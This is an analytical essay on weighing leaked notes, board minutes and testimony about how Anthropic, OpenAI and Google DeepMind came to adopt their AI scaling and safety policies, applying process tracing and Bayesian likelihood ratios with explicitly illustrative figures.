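In 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest in OpenAI, and Amodei gave his colleagues a list of safety demands. According to Tech Brew, his top demand was to keep the merge-and-assist clause. As the deal was closing, he found that Microsoft had gained the power to veto any such merger. His notes describe a confrontation with Altman over the provision. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he did not remember the confrontation. Pixel Envy observed that Altman seemed unable to remember much about many of the accusations.

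Willison (2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI's July 2019 announcement of the deal, in which the company said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. The passage does not mention mergers. Willison was tracing a different condition, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. That condition appeared to end on 27 April 2026. Readers could easily confuse it with the merger condition, since both depended on AGI and involved Microsoft.

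The contract would show whether Microsoft had a veto over mergers and how far it went. Large investors often ask for a say over mergers, so Microsoft may not have had the Charter in mind. The Charter does not use the word "merge", so even with the veto in place, OpenAI could have kept part of its promise by no longer competing with a rival, though Microsoft might have had other ways to object.

If Amodei's account is right, he learned early that a company can leave a promise on its website while signing a contract that makes that promise hard to keep. He may have had that lesson in mind when Anthropic required its board to approve changes to the RSP after consulting outside trustees. No published excerpt connects the two, and careful founders might have chosen the same rule without that experience.

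An earlier dispute may help explain why he wanted commitments in writing. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow described a discussion among OpenAI's leaders about offering AGI to competing world powers, including Russia and China. Some employees threatened to quit. Hagey reported that Amodei found the idea completely unacceptable and Brockman did not. Brockman maintains that he never seriously considered auctioning AI to governments, and OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had discussed. The two press accounts may not be independent, because Hagey could have spoken to Amodei or to people who had read his notes.

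The same problem affects the wider complaint about Altman. Fortune (2025) had already drawn on Karen Hao's book for the Amodeis' criticisms of him after they left OpenAI, so Dario Amodei's view did not first appear in April 2026. But the book and the notes both draw on him, so they are not independent sources.

### How Karnofsky voted

Leaked notes can also conflict with a company's official records. Holden Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board when it voted on the restructuring that gave the nonprofit a for-profit arm. Farrow and Marantz describe notes from the time that record him voting against it, but the official minutes list him as abstaining. OpenAI told the reporters that several employees also recalled him abstaining.

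In his interview with The Verge, Farrow said a lawyer in the meeting had warned that a vote against "could trigger too much scrutiny", which may explain the difference. If so, someone may have softened Karnofsky's vote in the minutes. Or Karnofsky may have said no, heard the lawyer, and agreed to abstain, in which case the notes and the minutes could each be accurate about a different moment. The note-taker may also have mistaken an objection in the discussion for a vote.

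Minutes are normally strong evidence of how a director voted. Suppose, with invented figures, that a secretary writes "abstained" for 98% of real abstentions and 2% of votes against. That entry would then be 49 times as likely after a real abstention as after a vote against. But if a lawyer had just warned those present about a recorded "no", the secretary might write "abstained" for 50% of votes against, and the entry would be only about twice as likely after a real abstention.

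The employees' memories add less evidence than one might expect from so many people, because they were recalling a vote from years earlier and some of them may have read the minutes since. OpenAI also had an interest in their answer, because Musk was challenging its for-profit structure in court at the time. Karnofsky could say what he remembers, but he now works for a competitor and is married to its president. The secretary's notes from the meeting would be better evidence than any of these recollections, but they may be gone, because lawyers commonly advise companies to discard such notes once the board has approved the final minutes.

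Anthropic has disclosed that its board approved the RSP. If the board's minutes on the approval become public, they should be reliable on the date and the text the directors saw. A recorded unanimous vote would be weaker evidence that every director supported the policy, because a company's lawyers have reasons to keep objections out of a document that a court might read.

Farrow pointed out that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, shareholders could demand more of its records under section 220 of Delaware's corporate law, which lets them inspect a company's books for a proper purpose. Such demands tend to produce formal records first, so shareholders who wanted to know how Karnofsky voted might receive the disputed minutes.

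### Leike's e-mail to the board

Jan Leike's 2023 e-mail to OpenAI's directors, in which he complained that safety came behind products and capabilities, is easier to date. He sent it after GPT-4's release that March and before the directors fired Altman, so he wrote it without knowing about the firing. He was also writing to people who could act on his complaint.

The e-mail also makes his public criticism more credible. He had told the board much the same thing in 2023, so he did not invent his complaint about "shiny products" when he resigned in May 2024 to prepare for his move to Anthropic. He still had an interest in the matter, since his team stood to gain from more attention to safety.

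Reporters may have left out the part of the e-mail that would help trace the origins of the Preparedness Framework. In the published sentences, Leike describes the company's priorities but does not propose thresholds, tests or a right for the board to reverse release decisions. If the full text includes such a proposal, it would be an early internal request for something like a scaling policy. The directors' replies would matter almost as much. An exact date would also help show whether the e-mail could have influenced OpenAI's decision to create Leike's superalignment team, which it announced in July 2023.

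### Checking a leaked paper

The first question about a leaked document is whether it is authentic, and the best check is an independent copy. The opening line that Farrow and Marantz quote from one of Sutskever's memos, about "a consistent pattern" of lying, matches what lawyers read aloud at his deposition. Nobody has published a second copy of Amodei's notes. Without one, a researcher can ask the supposed author, or look for small details that a forger would be unlikely to know and that other records confirm. A genuine document may still contain false statements, so proving that Amodei wrote a sentence about Altman shows only what Amodei thought.

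A story needs these checks even when many people repeat it. Farrow told WNYC Studios that he had received close to a dozen calls from officials, investment firms and competitors about the unsupported rumors concerning Altman's private life, and that many people in the industry treated the rumors as common knowledge.

A researcher also needs to know what is missing. An e-mail without its replies can make a problem look ignored when somebody fixed it the next day. In a collection, gaps in dates or numbering can reveal that someone removed pages. Researchers can't check magazine excerpts for such gaps, so the most useful thing for a historian to request from Farrow and Marantz might be a list of the documents with their dates and authors.

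It is also unclear who leaked Amodei's notes, and why at that time. They became public weeks after his company and OpenAI had quarreled over a Pentagon contract, when Musk's trial was about to start and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. Any of these events would give someone a motive. But Farrow and Marantz worked on the article for 18 months, and their source may have handed over the notes before any of these events was expected. The date of the handover is better evidence of the motive than the date of publication, but only the reporters and their source know it.

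### No leaks about the RSP or DeepMind's framework

No leaked message from Anthropic or Google DeepMind about drafting or adopting its scaling policy is publicly known. Anthropic's internal messages do sometimes leak. The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026) reported that Amodei had told employees that OpenAI's Pentagon deal was "safety theater". He wrote this within days of Anthropic's release of version 3.0 of the RSP, but no comparable message about the new RSP has surfaced.

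Marantz told WNYC Studios that if Sutskever's memos had contained a simple smoking gun, people would have known about it long before. That may explain the difference. Dramatic documents leak first because they are easy to understand and embarrass somebody. An exchange about whether to test a model at every fourfold or sixfold increase in effective compute would interest few reporters, though it could show which company borrowed from which.

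The absence of leaks is therefore weak evidence that the policies were uncontroversial inside the companies. Suppose a bitter fight over the RSP would have had a 30% chance of producing a leak by now, and a calm process a 2% chance. The probability of seeing no leak is then 98% if the process was calm and 70% if there was a fight, a ratio of only 1.4 to 1 in favor of a calm process.

### Calls and disappearing messages

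A leak can only reveal what someone wrote down and kept. Many messaging services let the sender set a timer that deletes a message from both people's devices. The message then survives only if somebody copies or photographs it first. A screenshot usually lacks the metadata that would help to prove when the message was sent and whether anyone altered it.

Employees have more reason to screenshot a disappearing message when they think a manager is lying than when they are discussing the wording of a safety threshold. The messages that survive therefore tend to make the company look more quarrelsome than it was. Fear of leaks, which led Sutskever to send his memos as disappearing e-mails, can also shrink the record. The disclosures of 2026 gave executives at all three companies more reason to be careful about what they put in writing.

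Phone calls and conversations leave even less of a record. Farrow said that some people inside OpenAI felt that others had deliberately kept certain matters undocumented, but usually colleagues who know each other well just talk instead of writing. Perhaps nobody took notes on the conversation in which Amodei says he and Christiano first discussed thresholds, or on any informal calls between British officials and Anthropic before September 2023. A calendar entry or phone bill could show that a call took place and how long it lasted, and a follow-up message might list what the two sides had agreed. The arguments that persuaded someone would survive only in the participants' memories, and interviewers have the best chance of recovering them if they ask soon and question each person separately.

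## Testing the explanations against the evidence

Political scientists often have to explain an event that happened only once, such as a president's decision not to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. They can't rerun the event, so many use process tracing. They work out which records they would expect to find if each explanation were true, then check whether those records exist. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out the standard tests and illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer.

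In a hoop test, an explanation is ruled out if it doesn't fit a certain fact. Passing proves little, because rival explanations may fit the fact too. For example, the British government's request could have caused Anthropic to write its RSP only if Anthropic started writing after the request. In a smoking-gun test, passing nearly proves an explanation, while failing weakens it only somewhat. An e-mail in which an Anthropic executive told staff to write a policy because a minister had asked for one would be a smoking gun, but the request could have had that effect without anyone saying so in an e-mail.

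Collier also describes a "straw in the wind", which shifts the balance slightly, and a "doubly decisive" test, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. He warned against treating the four types as rigid, and in a 2019 addendum he recommended newer work that puts evidence on a continuous scale, using Bayes' rule:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are how much more probable one explanation seemed than its rival before the evidence came in, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the first explanation is true than if the rival is. These invented figures show how the four tests fit on the scale:

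| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if the rival is true | Finding it multiplies the odds by | A thorough search that finds nothing multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 99% | 50% | 2 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 0.4% | 50 | 0.8 |
| Doubly decisive | 99% | 1% | 99 | 0.01 |

### Would Anthropic have acted without the rise in attention?

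"The founders' beliefs mattered" and "public attention mattered" can both be true, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence against the other. To use the rule, a historian has to choose claims that can't both be true. For example, either Anthropic would have adopted a policy in 2023 without the rise in attention, or it would not have. The probabilities below are illustrative.

Anthropic publicly credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. It would probably have done so under either claim, say with a probability of 0.9 in each case, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1. The credit identifies a designer but doesn't change the odds between the two claims.

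Suppose someone found an internal draft of the policy, reliably dated to before ChatGPT's release. The chance of such a draft might be 0.5 if Anthropic would have acted without the release, but only 0.05 if it would not have. The draft would then be 10 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. A historian who began with even odds on the first explanation would end at 10 to 1, or about 91%. One who began at 1 to 4 would end at 10 to 4, or about 71%.

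Nobody has found such a draft. If a researcher had searched all of Anthropic's files without success, the odds of the first claim against the second would fall by roughly half (0.5 ÷ 0.95). But no outsider has searched the files. If a draft had only a 2% chance of becoming public by now, the chance of seeing no public draft would be 99% under the first claim and 99.9% under the second, so its absence is almost no evidence for either claim.

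### Counting one source three times

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only when the reports are independent, and the accounts of GPT-4 Turbo's safety review were not. Starting from even odds, three independent reports with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 27, which raises the probability to about 96%. If all three reports repeat one source, the ratio remains 3 and the probability rises only to 75%.

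Because many reports are partly independent, the right ratio for a second report is how many times more likely it is under one claim than the other, given that the first report exists. Dario Amodei's recollection that he and Paul Christiano first discussed the idea in late 2022 has spread through a video, transcripts and forum posts. Once a historian has counted the video, each of the others has a ratio of 1, which means it adds no evidence.

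The recording of the founders' conversation released by Anthropic contains a little more evidence. The colleague who asked whose idea the RSP was suggested an answer, "Was you and Paul?", before Amodei replied, so someone else at the company already associated the idea with the two men. The colleague may have learned this from Amodei, so an extra ratio of 1.5 seems generous. That ratio would also apply only to the names, since the colleague did not mention a date.

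### When Anthropic's founders were drafting

*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, delivered in November 2023, are a more useful clue about timing. Amodei said he had spent 10–20% of his time on the RSP for three months, writing several drafts from scratch and devising the system of AI Safety Levels. Another co-founder, whom he did not name, had spent half their time on it for three months. Assuming about 65 working days each, the two founders spent roughly 40 to 45 days on it in total.

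Anthropic published the policy on 19 September, so if the three months of drafting ran without a break, they began by about 19 June. The British government sent its formal request in September, too late to explain why Anthropic started work, so that explanation fails a hoop test. The White House commitments of 21 July also came after drafting had begun, although officials and companies had presumably discussed them beforehand. The rise in attention passes the test easily, because ChatGPT had been out for more than six months when drafting began.

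This dating depends on Amodei's word. He was advising other companies that "deep executive involvement is critical", so he had a reason to exaggerate the hours, but no obvious reason to backdate the start of the work to before his hosts' request. He was also speaking only six weeks after the policy came out.

In the same speech, Amodei said that the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano headed, had "initially suggested" such policies. A year later, he described himself as part of the first conversation about them. Both accounts could be true if Christiano made the suggestion in that conversation, but the earlier one contains no evidence that Amodei contributed to the idea.

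There may also have been a gap of six months or so between that conversation and the founders' intensive drafting, during which officials became much more interested in AI. One founder recalled visiting the White House with Amodei in 2023 and paraphrased the officials' message as "We've got our eye on you guys". If Anthropic needed outside attention to act, we would expect a burst of work in mid-2023. But by Amodei's account the company was also waiting for Christiano to design the scheme, which would produce a similar gap. The gap is therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5 in favor of the view that attention was necessary.

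### The board crisis and the Preparedness Framework

The claim that the board crisis produced the Preparedness Framework fails a hoop test, because OpenAI had announced in late October that it was planning such a policy. OpenAI later edited that announcement, but it is very unlikely to have added the plan then. The Decoder's *OpenAI's newest safety team prepares for catastrophic AI risks*, a news report written before the UK summit, describes the same planned policy. OpenAI's summit update also described a policy in development. It was dated 26 October, 22 days before the firing and 53 days before the framework came out.

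A weaker claim, that the crisis changed what was in the framework, survives this test. Collier advises researchers to describe a process carefully at successive moments before trying to explain how it changed. For the framework there are three such moments:

| | Late October 2023: OpenAI's announcement | 6 December: Aleksander Mądry's statement to senators | 18 December: the published framework |
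|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Persuasion; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; autonomous replication | The same areas, with "model autonomy" as the fourth, plus a search for unknown risks | The same areas and search |
| Response | Capability tests and "a spectrum of protective actions" | Thresholds that trigger changes to security, development and deployment | Four risk levels, with limits on release and further development |
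| Oversight | "A governance structure for accountability and oversight" | An internal advisory body drawn from across the company | A Safety Advisory Group advises, and leadership decides |
| The board's role | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Can reverse leadership's decisions |

OpenAI had settled on the risks and the general approach before the crisis. Even the search for unknown risks had a precedent in October, when OpenAI opened a contest to find "less obvious areas of concern". The main element that first appears after the crisis is the board's role. On the day the policy launched, Axios reported that the chief executive would make the day-to-day decisions and the board would be informed.

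If the crisis produced the board's new power, the October texts could not have mentioned it. If the power was already in a draft, those short summaries might still have left it out, perhaps 70% of the time. Its absence therefore favors the crisis explanation by a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. But Mądry did not mention the power to senators 19 days after the firing either, when he had good reason to tell them about any new check on OpenAI's executives. His omission roughly cancels out that small advantage.

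In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi connected the oversight rules to "recent events at OpenAI", which he said had emphasized the importance of good governance. He was an outside commentator, so his remark is evidence of how readers saw the framework, not of why OpenAI wrote it that way. OpenAI's staff could have anticipated this reaction and strengthened the board's role because of it.

None of OpenAI's October announcements gave a deadline for the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the crisis hastened or delayed its release.

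### Other explanations for OpenAI's policy

The British government's request does help explain why OpenAI announced its plans when it did. According to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), officials asked companies to describe their policies in nine areas, starting with responsible capability scaling. OpenAI's reply has nine sections, and the first is about the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI announced its policy in response to a question about such policies.

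A company without a policy may promise one when a government asks, so the request could also have caused OpenAI to start work. An internal record of the planned policy from before September, such as a budget for Mądry's team or his job description, would rule that out.

The White House commitments pass the same kind of test, because they came first. OpenAI linked its preparedness work to them in October and again in the framework, and Mądry did so in his statement. All three statements come from one company, so they count as one report. They show that OpenAI wanted people to see the framework as a way of keeping its promises. The July commitments could have given the company a reason to write the framework, or just a convenient way to present it.

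OpenAI has recently given the evaluators more credit. In 2023 it only acknowledged that other organizations had published Responsible Scaling Policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, states that the company's approach "draws on" the proposal "first introduced by METR". OpenAI had reason to be careful in a legal document and gained little by crediting METR. But the statement describes its approach in 2026, after METR's idea had been spreading through the industry for three years. As evidence about the drafting in 2023, it might deserve a ratio of 2.

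### How little there is on Google DeepMind

Almost all the evidence about DeepMind's framework comes from the company itself. Historians have the framework, its list of contributors and the company's announcements. No designer has published a detailed account of how the framework began, and the public record contains no leaked drafts, sworn testimony or former employee's account of it.

Those texts support every explanation about equally. Google DeepMind's first framework cites four outside influences. The announcement reproduced in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* adds another possible influence, the company's own research, by describing the framework as building on "our research on evaluating critical capabilities". A company would have written this whether it was mainly following its own researchers or catching up with its competitors.

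Google DeepMind (2023) wrote in its reply to the British government that the technology secretary had asked in September about seven areas of safety, but the government's paper lists nine. The company may have grouped the areas differently, or officials may have added two later. If responsible capability scaling was one of the additions, the original letter can't have prompted anyone to write a scaling policy. Anyone could request the letters from the government under its freedom of information law.

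DeepMind published its framework more than six months after that reply, so the request did not quickly produce a policy. The next summit is a more plausible explanation for the release date. Three days after releasing the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) published its hopes for "this week's AI Seoul Summit", so staff were preparing material for the summit at about the same time.

A rough calculation shows how strongly the timing suggests that DeepMind was aiming for the Seoul summit. About 28 weeks passed between the UK summit and the framework's release. If the Seoul summit had no influence, the chance of a release in the last of those weeks was about 1 in 28. If DeepMind was aiming for the summit, the chance might be 70%. That is about 20 times as high, which looks like strong evidence.

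But the historian picked out that week after seeing the release date. A release just after Anthropic's or OpenAI's announcements, or during a big Google event, would have looked just as meaningful. If four of the 28 weeks would have seemed significant, the ratio falls to 0.7 ÷ (4/28), or about 5. The summit probably did influence the date, but that is only weak evidence about why DeepMind wanted a framework.

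### Five questions, three companies

The table applies the five questions about origins to each company. "Documented" means that the answer appears in a public text from the time. "Attested" means that the answer comes only from participants, and no public record from the time confirms it. A documented answer can still be misleading, because companies wrote most of these texts about themselves.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
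|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the idea? | **Documented:** Christiano and ARC Evals. **Attested:** Amodei's share in it | **Attested:** it drew on METR's proposal. **Unknown:** who first suggested a policy inside OpenAI | **Documented:** four outside influences and its own research. **Unknown:** which of them mattered most |
| Who decided to adopt it? | **Documented:** the board approved it. **Attested:** two founders led the work. **Unknown:** who objected | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
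| Why at that date? | **Unknown** | **Documented:** OpenAI announced its plans for the UK summit. **Unknown:** why it published in December | **Unknown**, though the Seoul summit is a good guess |
| Who shaped the wording? | **Documented:** ARC Evals advised. **Attested:** Amodei wrote drafts, and ARC Evals helped draft a testing method | **Documented:** the Preparedness team had the job. **Unknown:** who wrote what | **Documented:** the names of those who developed it, and METR's advice. **Unknown:** who wrote what |
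| What kept it in force? | **Documented:** revisions and a published list of lapses. **Attested:** why Anthropic dropped its central promise | **Documented:** an update in April 2025. **Unknown:** whether anyone tried to weaken or drop it | **Documented:** updates in 2025 and 2026. **Unknown:** the internal debate behind them |

No company has a documented reason for publishing its policy when it did. Timing is also what governments, competitors and public attention are most likely to have affected, which helps explain why the argument over credit has lasted so long.

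Most of the attested answers concern Anthropic. Its founders like discussing the RSP in public, and several people who worked on it write on forums where critics question them. DeepMind's staff have said too little for a fair comparison, so the greater amount of testimony from Anthropic doesn't show that individuals mattered more there, though they may have.

### What participants cannot know

Even a complete set of honest interviews would not settle whether Anthropic would have acted without the rise in attention. Amodei can report what he did and thought in 2023, but he could only guess what Anthropic would have done if ChatGPT had flopped. He would also be guessing with knowledge of how things turned out and a reputation to protect.

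Participants can still supply facts that make one answer more likely. Instead of asking Amodei whether he would have done it anyway, an interviewer could ask:

- Who was working on the idea in February 2023?
- Had anyone set a date for finishing it?
- Did anyone suggest a similar policy before ChatGPT, and what happened to the suggestion?

The claim that Anthropic needed no push would be weaker if nobody had worked on the policy before officials started calling, and stronger if the founders had already set aside time and staff for it. People involved can recall whether either happened, and e-mails or calendars could confirm what they say.

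Sometimes an event has more than one cause that would have been enough to produce it. The founders' beliefs alone might have led Anthropic to adopt a policy in 2023, and so might pressure from rising public attention. If so, Anthropic would have adopted a policy without that pressure, even though the pressure was enough to produce one. Whether Anthropic would have acted anyway is therefore a different question from whether public pressure contributed, and people arguing about credit often answer one when their opponents have asked the other.

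Meta, Microsoft and Amazon faced the same rise in attention without quickly adopting comparable policies, so attention alone was not enough. Every leading company experienced that rise in 2023, so comparing them can't show whether attention was necessary.

The period before ChatGPT is the nearest substitute for a case without public attention. Anthropic had existed for more than a year by then and had not published a scaling policy. OpenAI had its Deployment Safety Board, and according to recollections in *Anthropic leadership conversation*, all three companies had started working on tests for dangerous capabilities. Several parts of a scaling policy therefore appeared without much public pressure, but a complete policy did not. This is modest evidence that attention was needed. It is weakened by the fact that models were less capable in 2022 than in 2023, since a company that would have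 adopted a policy anyway might reasonably have waited until its models seemed more dangerous.

Companies that adopted policies later provide another comparison. *The current state of RSPs*, a summary written more than a year after the idea became public, listed only Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind as having something like an RSP. Several others had promised to publish one by February 2025. When Paris hosted an AI summit that month, Anthropic welcomed commitments to safety plans from "over 16" companies.

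A summit deadline seems to have led companies to act when two years of headlines had not. This makes the government explanation more plausible in general, but it is weaker evidence about the first three companies. The later companies had published examples to copy and could see their competitors making the same promise, while Anthropic had neither advantage in September 2023.

### Are the probabilities arbitrary?

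Nobody has measured how often companies write early drafts of their safety policies, so critics can fairly ask where a figure like 0.5 comes from. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, argue that a probability in this kind of work is a rational degree of belief given the limited information a person has, and does not have to be a counted frequency. Historians who disagree about the 0.5 can ask each other for their reasons.

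Researchers who leave out the numbers still have to judge how likely the evidence is. Collier discusses a suspect in "Silver Blaze" who seems too timid to have struck a savage blow. If timid people never do such things, the suspect fails a hoop test and is innocent. If they rarely do, his timidity is only a straw in the wind, which is weak evidence of innocence. To choose between the tests, a researcher has to decide how rarely timid people do such things, and readers can't see that decision from the test's name.

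Bennett (2022) makes a similar point in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book, repeating a colleague's remark that Bayesian analysis makes transparent the judgments researchers "had to be making anyway". In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) show the difference in practice by reworking one of Fairfield's own studies, about taxing economic elites. They replace the named tests she originally used with explicit probabilities.

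A historian can also check whether a conclusion depends on the exact figures. Suppose one reader thinks the imaginary early draft deserves a ratio of only 3 and another thinks 40, and that their prior odds range from 1 to 4 against to 4 to 1 in favor. The results look like this:

| Prior odds that Anthropic would have acted anyway | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 43% | 91% |
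| 1 to 1 | 75% | 98% |
| 4 to 1 | 92% | 99% |

The draft should make every reader more confident in the claim, but a skeptic who considers it weak evidence can still reasonably doubt the claim. To resolve their disagreement, readers could discuss what a company that needed outside pressure would have been writing in 2022, because their likelihood ratios depend on it.

The numbers can give a false sense of precision, and a history should never give a figure like "91%" without the assumptions behind it. For scaling policies, though, mistakes about independence are probably more dangerous than mistakes about any single probability. Someone who treats three copies of one story as three independent witnesses uses a ratio of 27 instead of 3, a ninefold error, and can make the same mistake without writing down any numbers.
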